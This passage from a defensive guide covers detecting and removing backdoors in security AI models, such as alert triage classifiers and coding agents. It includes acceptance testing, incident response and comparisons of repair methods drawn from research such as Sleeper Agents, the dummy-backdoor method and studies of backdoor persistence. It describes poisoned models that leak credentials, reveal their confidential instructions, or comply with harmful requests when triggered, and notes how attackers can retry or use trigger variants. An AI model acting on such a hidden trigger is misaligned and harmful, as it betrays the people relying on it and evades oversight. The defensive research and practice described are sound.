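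A model that analyses threat reports writes longer answers, so BAIT can look for a planted sentence, and a team with the model's weights can also search for memorised poison. In both scans, the team should replace the general questions with requests to summarise real reports. Stock phrases will cause false alarms. For example, BAIT may flag a company's standard disclaimer as an attacker's sentence if the model learned from that company's reports. None of the four studies tested a model trained on threat reports, and both scans would probably miss a planted error in a single word, such as the name of a country. Checking the model's answers about well-documented attacks is a better way to find such errors.

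The evidence for scanning is strongest for code generators, because CodeScan was tested on the kind of model and attack that a buyer would worry about. The team can run CodeScan once for each weakness that would matter most in its products. If the team has the weights, it can also search for memorised poison, though the evidence for that method on code comes from only six backdoors. A model that labels code as vulnerable or safe is a classifier, so it needs the same approach as an alert model, along with the renaming test described earlier.

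### An acceptance procedure

No published detection rate measures how well a scanner works on a team's own type of security model. In the procedure below, the team therefore tests the scanner before relying on its result.

1. Verify the model's signature and scan its files for malware before loading it.
2. List the behaviours that would do most harm, and collect confirmed examples to test each one. For an alert model, these would include malicious alerts from separate incidents.
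3. Fine-tune several copies of a trusted base model on similar security data. Leave some clean and plant harmless test backdoors in others, using the number of poisoned examples and the type of answer that the team considers realistic.
4. Run the chosen scanners on these copies. Discard a scanner that misses most of the planted backdoors or flags most of the clean copies.
5. Scan the model under review with the same settings. Try each suspected trigger on new test examples and on the base model.
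6. Repeat the scan after further fine-tuning or after adding an adapter.
7. Record the exact version of the model, the scanner and its settings, the backdoors it found and missed in step 4, and the behaviours that nobody tested.

If the scanner finds all ten test backdoors of one type, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the scanner would catch at least 74 per cent of similar ones. If it finds none of ten backdoors that make the model answer "benign", a clean scan provides no useful evidence about that type of attack.

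A clean scan shows only that a particular method, with particular settings, did not find the kind of trace it is designed to detect. The model may still have a backdoor or natural trojans, and its training data may still be flawed.

How much a clean scan lowers the risk depends on what share of real backdoors are of types the scanner can detect. Suppose 1 in 100 models offered to a team has a backdoor, and the scanner raises no false alarms. If it catches 88 per cent of all backdoors, a clean result lowers the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If half of the backdoors are of types it cannot detect, and it catches 88 per cent of the rest, the risk falls only to about 0.56 per cent.

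## Removing a backdoor or replacing the model

By the time a scan finds a likely backdoor, or a supplier announces that a data source was corrupt, the suspect model may have been making decisions for months. Dealing with any intruders it let in is more urgent than repairing it, because the repair won't remove them.

### The order of work

1. Take automatic decisions away from the model. It can still suggest verdicts, but analysts, detection rules or an older version should decide which alerts to close. The team should also stop using the model's verdicts as training labels.
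2. Copy the weights, adapters, training data, run records, and stored inputs and answers. A repair changes the weights, old logs expire, and the source's publisher may replace the corrupt files.
3. Use the provenance records to find every run and model that the suspect data reached.
4. Re-examine past verdicts, starting from the day the first affected model went into use. The team can run the stored inputs through an unaffected version and have analysts read the cases where the two disagree.
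5. Choose between repairing the model, rolling back to an earlier version and retraining.

The disagreements in step 4 may also reveal the trigger, for example if most of the alerts that only the suspect model dismissed share a user name. Some disagreements will have nothing to do with a backdoor, because a newer model should disagree with an older one about new threats.

### Further training on clean data

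The simplest repair is to train the model further on data the team trusts. In the small alert classifier from the first section, this would leave the backdoor intact, because clean alerts never contain the attacker's user name. In a large network, the backdoor probably shares weights with ordinary tasks, so clean training can weaken it, though only as a side effect.

Three studies show how much the results of further training vary. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made coding agents send stored credentials to an attacker, then trained the agents on 5,000 clean records of coding tasks. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tried clean fine-tuning on models that classify the sentiment of a text. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used input length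 to trigger a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions, then trained the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic.

| Study | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent, 7 billion | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent, 30 billion | 100% | 7% |
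| Lin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 96% | 41% |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 90% |
| Wen and colleagues | Model that leaks its instructions | Up to 100% | About 40% |

Other results also vary widely. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues put in a Llama model almost vanished after training on 100,000 clean examples, while *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some backdoors were completely erased and others persisted. The form of the trigger can matter as much as the model. After clean training, the Mistral model in the table responded to a one-word trigger 1.6 per cent of the time but to a long one every time.

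A team can't tell from a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs whether its backdoor still works. The news classifier built on the backdoored model was right 91.55 per cent of the time, compared with 91.68 per cent for one built on a clean model. The 7-billion-parameter coding agent solved more tasks after training than before, although its backdoor still worked.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the agents further with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving coding tasks. Attack success barely changed, ending at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. It also depended on the trigger's position. The 7-billion-parameter agent responded to 20 per cent of triggers at random positions but only 2 per cent of those at the earliest position, so a team that tested only the earliest position would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

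Even a low attack success rate after backdoor removal is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 7 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 52 per cent. At 20 per cent per attempt, it is 89 per cent.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the persistence of backdoors widely known by showing that some survived standard safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A later replication with two Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that removal depended on the model and on how the backdoor had been planted. It also predicts that fine-tuning the original models to talk like a pirate, which the 2024 paper did not try, would have removed their backdoors, but it could not test this without access to those models.

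### Training against a known trigger

If the team knows the trigger, it can write correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger. For Alice, these would be malicious alerts under her name labelled "malicious", along with some of her harmless alerts labelled "benign" so that the model doesn't learn to flag everything she does. Training on these examples directly targets the model's association between her name and safety, which ordinary clean data doesn't do.

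Training examples that contradict a backdoor have to cover every input that activates it. Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to a poisoned training set. Attack success fell from 97 to 78 per cent when the trigger was one exact length, but only from 99 to 95 per cent when any input above a certain length activated the backdoor.

Removing one trigger may leave others that work. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired image classifiers until the original trigger did no better than random guessing. They then searched for different patterns that moved the model's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger, and these worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Such searches can also find patterns that cause errors in a model with no backdoor, so part of that figure may not come from the poisoning. Still, a team should retest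 a repaired language model with synonyms of the trigger, in several positions and at several input lengths.

### Pruning, mixing and editing weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights or neurons to zero. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that removes neurons that are hardly active on clean inputs, on the theory that they serve the backdoor. In a security model, those neurons may instead help detect rare threats, so the team needs to run its test set of confirmed rare threats after pruning too.

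Mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. Averaging the two equally would halve the backdoor's changes to the weights, but it would also halve what the model had usefully learned about security, which is one reason to fine-tune it again afterwards. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, Fine-mixing, on three models, and average attack success afterwards was 19, 27 and 9 per cent. *Lethe* merges the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset, less than a tenth the size of the original training data.

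*Plato's Form* (2026) takes a more selective approach. It compares pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored models to build prototypes of how backdoors change weights. It then finds the layers of the suspect model that match a prototype and suppresses only the matching components. The paper reports a better balance between removing the backdoor and keeping the model useful than six other methods achieved, but the approach depends on having prototypes that resemble the real attack.

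### Planting a dummy backdoor

The "Dummy Backdoor" method, which Iwahana and colleagues published in June 2026, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model not to respond to that trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, this training also disables the original. The defender doesn't need to know the original trigger or have a clean model.

The researchers first checked whether different triggers have similar effects inside a model. They measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and compared the directions of those changes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types, such as a word and a literary style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

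They tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. To plant the dummy trigger, they trained an adapter on 200 harmful requests that contained it, with compliant answers, and 200 that didn't, with refusals. They then trained on 200 requests that contained the dummy trigger, this time with refusals as answers. The table shows how often the unknown trigger still worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after different repairs.

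| Repair | Inserted string | Literary style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Further training on refusals without a trigger | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Setting the smallest half of the adapter's weights to zero | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| BEEAR, which trains the model to resist disturbances in a middle layer | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

In reaching 8 per cent, BEEAR lowered the model's score for helpful answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method raised Llama's score slightly but lowered Mistral's by about half a point. Its two training stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Adding the dummy examples to suspect data before training worked about as well.

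The main limit is that the team has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, attack success fell only from 80 to 62 per cent on Llama and from 83 to 48 per cent on Qwen, and it did not fall on Mistral.

Lin and colleagues earlier proposed a similar method, in which defenders plant two backdoors of their own and train the model to make the backdoors' internal representations more alike. It left average attack success between 3 and 6 per cent, and they say it requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim. But in the example they describe in detail, the attacker's backdoor and the defenders' backdoors all made the model produce a fixed phrase, which may explain why the method worked there.

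For an alert model, the obvious dummy backdoor would make the model label malicious alerts "benign" when they contain an invented user name. Iwahana and colleagues did not test such a model, or an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model from the dummy a defender would probably choose. They report single runs with 99 test requests, so even one success in 99 is compatible with a true success rate of almost 5 per cent.

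### Measuring what a repair costs

Repairs can damage a model even when it has no backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight repair methods on poisoned image classifiers and on comparison models trained the same way with almost no poisoned data. Seven methods lowered the comparison models' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined those models.

Comparison with the twins also showed that some of the accuracy gains after repair were misleading. In a widely used benchmark, the poisoned models for three of the sixteen attacks had not finished training properly, and the fine-tuning used to repair them completed that training.

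A security team can apply the same repair to the last unaffected version of its model and compare how many threats of each type the two models stop detecting. If the unaffected version also stops detecting a rare type of malware, the repair method is causing the loss, and the team should try another.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What the team must know or have | Cost | Remaining uncertainty |
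|---|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | Trusted data | Low | High; attack success after it ranged from almost nothing to 90% |
| Training against the trigger | The trigger | Low | Variants and other triggers may still work |
| Pruning | Clean test data, including rare threats | Low | High; some backdoors barely weaken |
| Mixing weights | A clean model | Low to moderate | Part of the backdoor may remain |
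| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim | Minutes for a small model | Untested on alert models |
| Rollback | When the bad source entered, and a version from before then | Low, but newer threats go unrecognised | Low for that source, if the records are right |
| Retraining | The bad source and clean starting weights | Training, relabelling and testing | Low for that source, if the records are right |

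After any repair in the table, the team has to rely on tests to show that the backdoor is gone, whereas with rollback or retraining it relies on records showing that the corrupt data never reached the model. A team that downloaded a backdoored base model may have no clean version to return to. It then needs to start again from another publisher's model and use repair only as a stopgap.

### A corrupt feed in three of five updates

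Suppose a company updates its triage model every month from January to May, each time starting from the previous version's weights. In June it learns that an attacker controlled one of its data feeds from March onwards. The feed entered the last three updates, so versions 3, 4 and 5 are suspect and version 2 is the last unaffected one. (The figures below are invented.)

The team could patch version 5 and test it on the trigger it suspects. But the attacker had three months to plant other triggers, and a clean result wouldn't rule those out. Version 2 can't contain any of them, because its training ended before the attacker took control of the feed. If the attacker turns out to have controlled the feed since February, the team has to go back to version 1.

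The team loses some protection by rolling back from version 5 to version 2. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 malicious alerts involve threats that appeared after February. Both versions catch 90 per cent of the older threats, but version 5 catches 80 of the 100 new ones and version 2 only 45. Version 2 therefore misses 145 of the 1,000 alerts, compared with 110 for version 5, and all 35 extra misses are new threats.

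The team can recover most of that loss by running both versions and sending an alert to an analyst if either one flags it. A backdoor that makes version 5 answer "benign" can't hide an alert that version 2 flags. Alerts with the trigger get only version 2's protection, and analysts will get more false alarms. This works for a model that only sorts alerts, but a suspect model that can run commands should stay switched off.

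Meanwhile, the team rechecks the alerts that the suspect versions dismissed. Suppose versions 3 to 5 dismissed 270,000 alerts and version 2 would have flagged 2,700 of them. Reading those 2,700 at two minutes each would take analysts 90 hours. Version 2 doesn't recognise many of the new threats, so the team should also search the other dismissed alerts with detection rules written for those threats.

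To retrain, the team starts from version 2 and repeats the three updates without the feed. If each update had 10,000 examples and the feed supplied 2,000 of those each time, 24,000 remain. Some of these may be alerts that version 3 or 4 labelled, or tickets in which an analyst simply accepted the model's verdict, and people need to label those again. The relabelling will probably take longer than the training.

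The feed may also have been the only source on some threats, say 12 of the 60 malware families that appeared after February. The retrained model will be weak on those 12 until the team finds other data on them. Restoring the feed's accurate reports would be risky because an accurate report can still contain a trigger. The team should write new examples from an independent investigation and use detection rules for those families until the examples are ready.
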